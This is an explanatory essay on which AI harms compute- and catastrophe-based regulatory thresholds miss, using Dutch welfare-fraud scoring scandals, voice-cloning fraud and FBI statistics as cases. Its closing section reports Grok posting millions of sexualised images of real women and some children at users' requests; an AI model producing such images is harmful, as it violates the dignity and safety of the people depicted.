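# Which harms catastrophe-focused AI thresholds leave outside regulation

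## How a threshold decides which AI harms a law covers

The European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois place special duties on developers of the largest AI models, measuring size by the amount of computing used in training. These duties concern very large harms. For example, a developer has to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and decide how to address that risk.

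Many of the harms people already suffer from AI are not disasters individually, and the software that causes them may be small and cheap. For example, a fraud-scoring program may wrongly cut off a family's benefits, or a caller may use a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account. Critics say that laws built around size and catastrophe miss these harms. Defenders answer that the thresholds were never meant to cover them and that other laws do.

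### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts gradually as the model processes examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the standard academic defence of compute-based rules, distinguishes this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed.

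For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model reads a token and predicts the next one, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

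At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 9 × 10^24 operations, or roughly a week's work for 47,000 A100s at full speed. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, so the model falls 10% short. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it above the threshold.

Counting compute differently might also change whether the law covers a model. The EU's total includes later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. In 2024 they put fine-tuning at typically about 1% of the main run, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Adding 14% would raise the example to 1.03 × 10^25, so the law would cover it.

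### What sets off a legal duty

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

A capability threshold triggers legal duties when a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Such an ability is much closer to what lawmakers fear than the amount of computing used in training, but nobody can know whether a model has it until someone builds and tests the model. Developers know their training compute beforehand because they plan runs that cost millions of dollars, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing would cost about $7 million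 for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, assuming low chip rental prices and excluding staff. A threshold that high excludes universities and most small firms.

A use-based rule covers a system because of its purpose, such as sorting job applicants or deciding benefit claims, regardless of the system's size or ability. Even a program that runs on an office laptop can fall under it.

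President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report their safety test results and say how they protected the model against theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, but it still illustrates how such rules are made. The drafters had to choose a harm before they could choose a number, because a model specialised in biology may need very little compute to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler set out five questions for anyone writing a threshold, and they put the choice of risks before the choice of models, metric, number and duties.

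### The filters a harm must pass

A law covers an AI harm only if the harm meets every condition the law imposes. Laws can impose up to five such conditions, so a harm is not covered merely because the model that caused it exceeds a compute threshold.

| Filter | Condition for coverage | Example of what stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Training compute above a set figure | A small program that scores benefit claimants for fraud |
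| Developer revenue | Company income above a set sum | A voice-cloning tool from a start-up |
| Kind of event | The harm is of a type the law lists | Racial bias in hiring |
| Severity per incident | A minimum of deaths or damage in one event | Thousands of small thefts |
| The model's share in causing it | The model contributed substantially | An attack planned with facts from an ordinary web search |

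The size and revenue conditions limit which developers a law covers. Even for covered developers, the other conditions exclude some harms. Suppose swindlers use a covered developer's largest model to write messages that cost 600,000 people $2,000 each. The loss is $1.2 billion, and the state laws define a catastrophic risk partly by damage of over $1 billion. But they count only damage from a single incident, and on the natural reading each fraud is a separate incident. Diffuse harm is harm of this type, spread over many people in events too small to count as disasters.

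Compute has some bearing on diffuse harm. Heim and Koessler note that more capable models tend to have more users, so their biased outputs affect more people. But a severity test applied to each incident separately excludes this harm, however many people it affects. The EU's concept of systemic risk is broader, and the European Commission includes risks to fundamental rights in it.

### A poor proxy, or the wrong target

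Many critics of compute thresholds say that compute is a poor proxy for danger. Sara Hooker makes this case most fully in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when a model is used all increase capability while adding little or nothing to training compute. Aya 23 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also reports that one protein model had already exceeded the compute threshold for biological models sixfold without appearing decidedly riskier than its predecessors.

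Defenders of compute thresholds concede that compute measures risk imprecisely. Compute tracks a model's prediction error, which tracks its abilities, which track risk, but each link is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article that also favours thresholds, cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, as an example of risk from smaller models. When researchers set MegaSyn to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A compute threshold can therefore miss a danger of mass poisoning, which is the kind of harm it is meant to catch.

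The other objection is that the law targets the wrong harm, which better measurement cannot fix. A perfect measure of how much a model would help someone make biological weapons would solve the proxy problem for that risk. But a benefits-scoring program would still rate zero on that measure, and a family it misjudged would be no better off.

### How the wrong-target criticism developed

Complaints that a focus on catastrophe neglects other AI harms predate the thresholds. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that the letter had over 30,000 signatories, and describes the quarrel that followed as the beginning of an identity-based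 conflict between people worried about AI's existing social effects and people worried about its future power.

The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

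She and her three co-authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, answered the letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls the harms "real and present" and attributes them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. The list of harms, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes at length, includes exploited workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Much of this is the conduct of the biggest developers, so the early critics were hardly asking for more attention to small models. A size threshold would easily cover those companies, but a catastrophe law would still leave out their treatment of workers, because it is not the kind of event such a law lists.

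In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, said safety policy had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". She was speaking in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the British government's summit on AI safety. She granted that AI-made biological weapons and cyberattacks were profound threats, but she also described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her other examples included a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

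Harris wanted to add present harms to the list without removing any others. Two days before her speech, her administration had issued the 10^26 threshold in an order that, by her account, also set up a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. She also said that existing privacy and consumer protection laws applied to AI companies. Her speech therefore contains both the critics' complaint and much of the defenders' reply.

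Hooker applied the complaint to legal thresholds. She pointed out that in mid-2024 no deployed model met the American criterion and only a handful would meet the European one, although the models in use already posed considerable risk. She inferred that governments were guarding against future models and giving less weight to current ones, and she asked them to say openly which risks they had in mind. However, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months.

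Her remedy was a moving threshold, under which regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures, so that "current harms are not neglected". That would cover models people are using now, but it would do little about a simple scoring program in a welfare office, which would rank near the bottom of almost any index of performance. The program would be covered only if the index also considered how a model is used.

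The critics of 2025 start with how AI is used. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, Dinah van der Geest (2025) of ARTICLE 19, a human-rights organisation, takes her main example from the Dutch tax agency. Its system for risk-scoring benefit claimants used little compute but severely harmed families. She also imagines a small language model that screens asylum applications. In both cases, the danger comes from the decision at stake and the lack of human oversight. She links compute thresholds to "long-termist" thinking, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future, but she also says they are popular because compute is easy for regulators to measure and separates large companies from small ones. She would keep compute as one input among many and add impact assessments and sector-specific rules.

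*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares AI regulation to traffic law. A Ford F-150 pickup is heavier and stronger than a small Fiat, but a careful driver in an F-150 at 10 mph is less dangerous than a teenager in a Fiat at 90, and both vehicles are subject to the same speed limit. The comparison works up to a point, though many countries also require a special licence for heavy lorries in addition to the speed limit. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses. Their main proposal is to rate what a model is suited for, but these ratings could be voluntary, which would leave a wrongly rejected claimant without any new right.

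Both articles underrate the law they criticise. Frazier and Reddie say that the EU AI Act labels general-purpose systems "high-risk" based on compute, but the Act's term for those systems is "systemic risk". It uses "high-risk" for systems with sensitive uses, whatever their size. Van der Geest writes as if harm from systems below the compute threshold continues unchecked, and does not discuss the chapters of the Act that regulate uses.

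### The defence, and what it depends on

Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold as an initial filter. Regulators would use it to identify the few models that might cause large-scale harm and to require their developers to investigate that risk. Tests of each model's abilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. In a complete system, they write, "most requirements should not hinge on the amount of training compute". They would address discrimination in hiring, education or public services through rules on how AI is used, as well as some rules on the models themselves. Copyright and privacy duties should apply to all general-purpose models, and criminal law and liability for damage should not depend on compute at all.

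Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, also says that thresholds suit "anticipated" risks, from abilities that models may soon acquire, but are a poor tool against fake sexual images or racial bias. It adds that without a threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive danger tests of every new model, which would ruin start-ups. This is a fair reply to critics who dislike compute as a proxy, but it doesn't answer those who think thresholds target the wrong harms, since they aren't asking for a welfare-scoring program to be tested for its skill with pathogens.

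The defenders seem to be right that a rule about biological weapons is not defective because it omits hiring. But their case assumes that other rules cover what this one omits, and Heim and Koessler describe a complete framework that a given country may not have. An AI system can fall outside one threshold and still be regulated. A small hiring program is below every compute threshold, yet an employer who uses it may still be liable under discrimination law.

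Other laws may partly cover a harm that a threshold leaves out. Discrimination law may bind the employer but not the developer of the hiring program, and it helps only applicants who find out why they were rejected. Fraud law applies to a caller who uses a cloned voice, if the police can find him, but may put no duty on the company that sold the voice-cloning tool. These laws mostly act after the harm, whereas threshold laws require developers to act before it. Preemption can also turn a gap in one law into a gap in all of them, when a higher level of government overrides the state or local rules that had filled it.

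## Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands

Van der Geest's main example, the Dutch tax agency's scoring of benefit claimants, was part of a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Rotterdam and Amsterdam have also built models to find welfare fraud, and journalists have examined both models in unusual detail. European data protection law and Dutch equality law already applied to such systems. The three cases therefore give some idea of how much harm a small model can do and how well other laws deal with it.

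### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so families sometimes have to return money. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies largely on a July 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, describes how the model worked.

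The tax authority developed the model by comparing past applications that had proved correct with others that had proved incorrect. From this comparison it derived several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points. An application's risk score was the sum of its points, so applications that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones scored higher. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label a parent a fraudster but had no information about why the score was high. The model was also partly self-learning, so its scoring could change without a programmer rewriting it.

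One of the model's factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised a parent's score. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since the answer changed the score, even if the model treated all foreigners alike. The Data Protection Authority found that officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

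When the model selected a family, the tax authority suspended its payments immediately. Officials then asked for more evidence, often without saying what was missing. A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. Poorer families owed more because they had received more. If a family accused of fraud owed over €3,000, the tax authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the family pay in instalments.

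Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage, and some couples divorced. According to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026), the authorities took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care. The government plans to apologise to these children in January 2027.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee of inquiry's report published in December 2020, found that for years parents had no real chance of proving their innocence. It also found that the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave officials a reason to reclaim as much as possible. The cabinet resigned the next month. It admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality.

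### Victims and compensation

The latest official figures come from the compensation scheme, which closed to new applicants at the end of 2023. The government reported in a letter to the Dutch parliament that officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. Every parent they recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, that it had paid over €1.7 billion and that about 60% of recognised victims had received only the minimum. Dividing the total paid by the average gives roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

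The true number may be much lower. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people who had worked closely on the assessments said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said nobody could give a sound figure without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, at most about 22,000 of the compensated parents were real victims. The official figures also do not show how many victims the model selected, because parents can qualify for compensation whether or not it selected them.

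The €1.7 billion in compensation is well above the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk in the US state laws, but it covers tens of thousands of separate decisions, not one incident.

### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored all of its welfare recipients, about 30,000 people, for their likelihood of fraud, using a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped to build. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, went through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

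Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published their reconstruction of the system in 2023. They obtained the model and its code through freedom-of-information requests. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally disclosed it in the source code of some charts. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) confirms that the model used 315 variables. The joint article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), reports that the training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule.

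The variables included age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. Another 54 recorded caseworkers' subjective judgments. Some of these came from comment fields, which the city converted to 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if they had not. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note saying the opposite.

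Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are female, and gives each person a value. Training adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, and their combined values gave a risk score between 0 and 1.

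To find out what raised the score, Braun and colleagues changed one trait at a time for everyone in copies of the training data. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch, and 1.25 times as many when everyone was a woman as when everyone was a man. Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their overall share, but making everyone a parent of one child had only a small effect, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share.

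Age affected scores most, and young people scored highest. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880. Combining traits produced larger gaps. The model flagged more than five times as many people when everyone was treated as a migrant mother as when everyone was treated as a single Dutch man.

The WIRED article changes one imaginary claimant's details in a simulated ranking of 30,000 people, in which everyone above place 27,000 risked investigation. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam was in place 16,815. Making the claimant a woman added 4,542 places, and giving her two children added 2,134. A recent break-up after a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. Together these changes put her in place 28,717, high enough to risk investigation, although none of them is an offence.

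These tests show whom the model flagged, but not how often it was wrong about each group. Rotterdam refused to say how often investigators had found fraud among women, migrants or parents, so some groups may have broken the rules more often. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random. About 21% of randomly selected recipients had broken a rule, so about 32% of those the model flagged would have broken one, and the other 68% would have faced an investigation despite breaking none. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, reviewed the city's performance data for the journalists and called the model "essentially random guessing".

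### The model's training compute

The rule of thumb for language models does not apply to decision trees, but a rough estimate is easy to make. At each level of a tree, the training program looks for the question that best separates the fraud cases from the others. To find it, the program has to go through every variable for every person in the data. Multiplying the number of records by the numbers of variables, trees and levels gives the approximate total:

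12,707 × 315 × 500 × 5 ≈ 10^10 operations

The journalists reported the first three numbers. The estimate assumes each tree has five levels and the program performs one operation for each record and variable at each level. With nine levels, the total would be 1.8 × 10^10. With five levels and a hundred operations instead of one, it would be 10^12.

The EU's threshold is fifteen orders of magnitude above the basic estimate of the computing needed to train Rotterdam's model. A laptop performing a few billion operations a second could train the model in a few seconds. If the city had retrained it every second, it would have taken about 32 million years to reach the threshold.

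Even a rough estimate puts the tax authority's model far below the threshold too. On the same assumptions, a million past applications and 50 risk factors would give about 10^11 operations. A threshold low enough to include these models would also include a vast number of harmless statistical programs, so only a use-based rule could single these models out.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

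Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid the mistakes made elsewhere. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding a larger share of the applications with serious errors. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model with the city's help. MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw joined the investigation, and the Pulitzer Center carries MIT Technology Review's account, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

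Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a score. It considered 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Applicants who scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral, because other characteristics can be related to it. The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had experts check the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast,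 were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Whether a model is biased, and against whom, can depend on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
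| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the fourth suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. If the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

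The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and problem applications in the data. On the old applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the correction widened this gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

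The city's data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate.

The pilot went ahead in 2023, with nearly 1,600 real applications. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened these applications or only the model did. In both, the model flagged more people than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. Its bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

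Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags mainly to a cut-off score that was too low, but could not explain the reversal. Some of the reversal may have been chance, since the 1,600 applications produced relatively few wrong flags in each group.

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. It then relied on caseworkers again, even though its own tests had found them biased.

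Amsterdam's tests therefore protected applicants from a bad model, at least after the pilot's results were in, but they did not make the selection of applicants fair. Approval before use is also not enough, because the corrected model passed its bias tests on old applications but failed when the city used it on new ones.

### Did the rules or the model do the harm?

Much of the harm in the childcare scandal came from policy. Politicians and officials made the rules under which a family could lose all its benefits over a missing signature, and civil servants enforced them. The government began its harsher campaign against fraud in 2011, two years before the tax authority adopted the model. Officials found the 6,047 Ghanaian applicants by searching a database, without a risk score.

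Dutch welfare offices distrusted claimants long before they had algorithms. In 1984 a welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there had secretly recorded a male friend's visits. She won her case in court. Amsterdam's spokesperson said that the current national system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. Lighthouse Reports has described the model's role in two ways. Braun and colleagues call its extent unclear, while *The Limits of Ethical AI* says an algorithm played "a leading role". The more cautious description fits the evidence better because the official figures do not separate families the model selected from those officials found by other means.

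The tax authority's repayment rules probably explain most of the severity of the harm, and its model helps to explain who suffered. If the authority had chosen applications to check by lottery but kept its repayment rules, it would still have ruined families over small mistakes, though fewer of them would have been foreign. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what each family had been overpaid, in affordable instalments, foreign parents would still have faced discrimination through more checks and more suspended payments, but far fewer families would have lost their homes.

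The model itself also caused some harm. Families lost their payments as soon as it selected them, before an official had found any mistake. Officials could not see what had raised a score, so they could not tell parents why they had been selected or notice that citizenship was one of the reasons.

This makes the scandal weaker evidence for AI regulation than critics of compute thresholds suggest. A duty to test the model for bias would probably have removed the citizenship factor, but it would not have changed the repayment rules. Rotterdam is a better example for the critics, because the complaint there is that some groups faced far more intrusive investigations than others, and the model's ranking largely determined who faced them.

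### What existing law achieved

Both data protection law and equality law covered these systems. The Dutch General Equal Treatment Act prohibits direct and indirect discrimination on grounds such as race, nationality and gender. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that advises the government, has concluded that flagging people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. That conclusion is directly relevant to Rotterdam's model, which had about 20 variables related to language. Yet the WIRED article describes a legal grey area, because Dutch law gives welfare authorities broad powers to process sensitive data when looking for fraud.

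The Data Protection Authority exposed the tax authority's use of nationality, but only seven years after the model's introduction. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data. The fine went from one part of the state to another, and the families received none of it.

Amnesty blames the delay partly on secrecy and divided oversight. The tax authority had not assessed the model's human rights risks before using it, and several bodies each supervised part of its work. Parents could not find out how the model had scored them, so they could hardly bring a discrimination claim. Amnesty also criticises the flat payment of €30,000 because it offers no specific redress for discrimination.

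In Rotterdam, outside scrutiny worked somewhat faster. The city suspended its model in 2021, after four years of use and two years before the journalists published their findings. Government-backed auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city's own tests had shown that the model flagged some groups too often, and the city had changed the variables four times without solving the problem. Amsterdam tested its model for bias before and during the pilot, although the EU's AI Act had not yet set duties for benefits systems.

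Redress for the families in the childcare scandal is still incomplete. Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more, and many of these claims go through the foundation SGH. SGH was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), but it needs to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

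Some families have gone to court instead. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports on a couple from Nijverdal who had to repay tens of thousands of euros after the state wrongly labelled them fraudsters. A court ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully, but three years later they were still seeking compensation for their actual losses. An independent examination has linked their psychological problems, and their children's, to the scandal. In another case, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. The court published that ruling on 25 November 2026, thirteen years after the tax authority began using the model. Members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the case with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

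## Fraud with cloned voices and fake sexual images

In the Dutch cases, public bodies harmed people through official decisions, whereas private users, who may be anonymous or abroad, make most cloned voices and fake sexual images. Voice cloning falls outside the threshold laws because its models are far too small to meet any compute threshold. Size does not explain the gap for fake sexual images, since the best-known wave of them came from Grok, the chatbot of xAI, one of the largest AI developers.

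### From a short recording to a cloned voice

Voice cloning is a kind of text-to-speech, in which a program reads a written sentence aloud. Current models learn from thousands of speakers and can then imitate a new one without further training. *CloneShield* (2025), a paper on protecting recordings against cloning, divides the process into three parts. A speaker encoder turns a recording of the target's voice into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the person sounds. A text encoder encodes the sentence the user wants spoken. A decoder then combines the two outputs to produce speech in the target's voice.

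*From Tens of Hours to Tens of Thousands* (2025) explains that in many models the decoder predicts a series of audio tokens, which are short units of sound, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. A component called a vocoder then converts the tokens into a sound wave.

A voice-cloning model learns from transcribed recordings of many people. Training adjusts its parameters until it can reproduce a recording from the transcript and a sample of the same voice. Since different people say the same words, the model has to take the words from the transcript and the sound of the voice from the sample. This lets it imitate someone whose voice was not in the training data, given a sample of that voice.

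A few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) found that the imitation stopped getting noticeably closer to the real voice after about four seconds, but for the Turkish model in *Alania-2* (2026), the similarity score kept rising, from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to at least 0.64 with 20 to 30 seconds. Many voicemail greetings and online videos are long enough to provide such a sample. Poor recordings are a bigger obstacle, since loud background noise made the Turkish model skip between 29% and 49% of the words. With a clean sample, it starts speaking in about a tenth of a second, fast enough for a telephone conversation.

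### The training compute of voice-cloning models

The model in *ZipVoice* (2025) has about 123 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 100,000 hours of speech. The rule of thumb for language models gives a rough figure for its training compute if short slices of audio take the place of text tokens. At 100 slices a second, 100,000 hours contain 3.6 × 10^10 slices, so going through all the recordings once takes about:

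6 × (1.23 × 10^8) × (3.6 × 10^10) ≈ 2.7 × 10^19 operations

Developers usually train on the data several times. Even a hundred passes would take 2.7 × 10^21 operations, about 1/3,700 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 1/37,000 of the US states' threshold of 10^26.

Adapting an existing model takes less computation than training a new one. *BanglaBox* (2026) adapted an open voice-cloning model to Bangla in about 28 hours on one Nvidia H100, a faster chip than the A100. At the H100's rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, the run used at most about 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the run costs $84.

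A scammer only needs to download a finished model, or pay for an online service, and supply a recording of the voice to be cloned.

### The Arup theft

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but stopped doubting after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a realistic imitation made with AI. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts before checking with head office.

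Hong Kong police believed that the scammers had downloaded videos of the real people and used AI to add false voices. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, later told the World Economic Forum that he had tried to make a deepfake of himself with open-source software and that it took about 45 minutes.

Even if the swindlers had used the world's largest model, the theft would not have been a catastrophe under the US state laws, because the loss was a fortieth of the required $1 billion. California's law mentions "theft by false pretense", but only for a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, and here people were in charge.

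### What the fraud statistics can show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime, and its report for 2025 was the first to count complaints related to AI. The methods listed by KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) include voice clones, fake social media profiles, forged identity documents and invented videos of public figures or relatives. PPC Land gives the totals, from which the averages follow:

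| | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that refer to AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of the losses, so their average loss was about twice the overall average. That difference may partly reflect the type of fraud rather than the use of AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI. All other AI-related fraud accounted for about $261 million, including losses from calls with cloned voices.

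The FBI warned that its AI figures could be too low, iTnews reports. A case counts only if the complaint refers to AI, and a victim who found the voice convincing may never suspect a clone. Some victims may also blame AI when a person imitated the voice, which would inflate the figures. The totals also include frauds that would have succeeded without AI, since scammers were phoning grandparents and pretending to be a grandchild in trouble long before they could clone a voice.

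For compute thresholds, the most important gap in the data is that victims rarely know which tool the scammer used, so nobody can divide the $893 million between models above and below a threshold. One fraud may also involve both, if a large chatbot writes the script and a small model generates the voice.

British figures also don't separate fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, reported that criminals stole £1.17 billion through payment fraud in 2024. It classifies scams in which the victim authorised the payment according to the story the swindler told, so a theft like Arup's would be "CEO fraud" whether the swindler used a cloned voice or an ordinary email.

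### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed, in bikinis or in sexual positions. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

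The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, produced a larger estimate. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65%, or about 3 million images in all, including an estimated 23,000 of children. The two estimates are compatible because the larger one covers slightly more days and also includes men and children.

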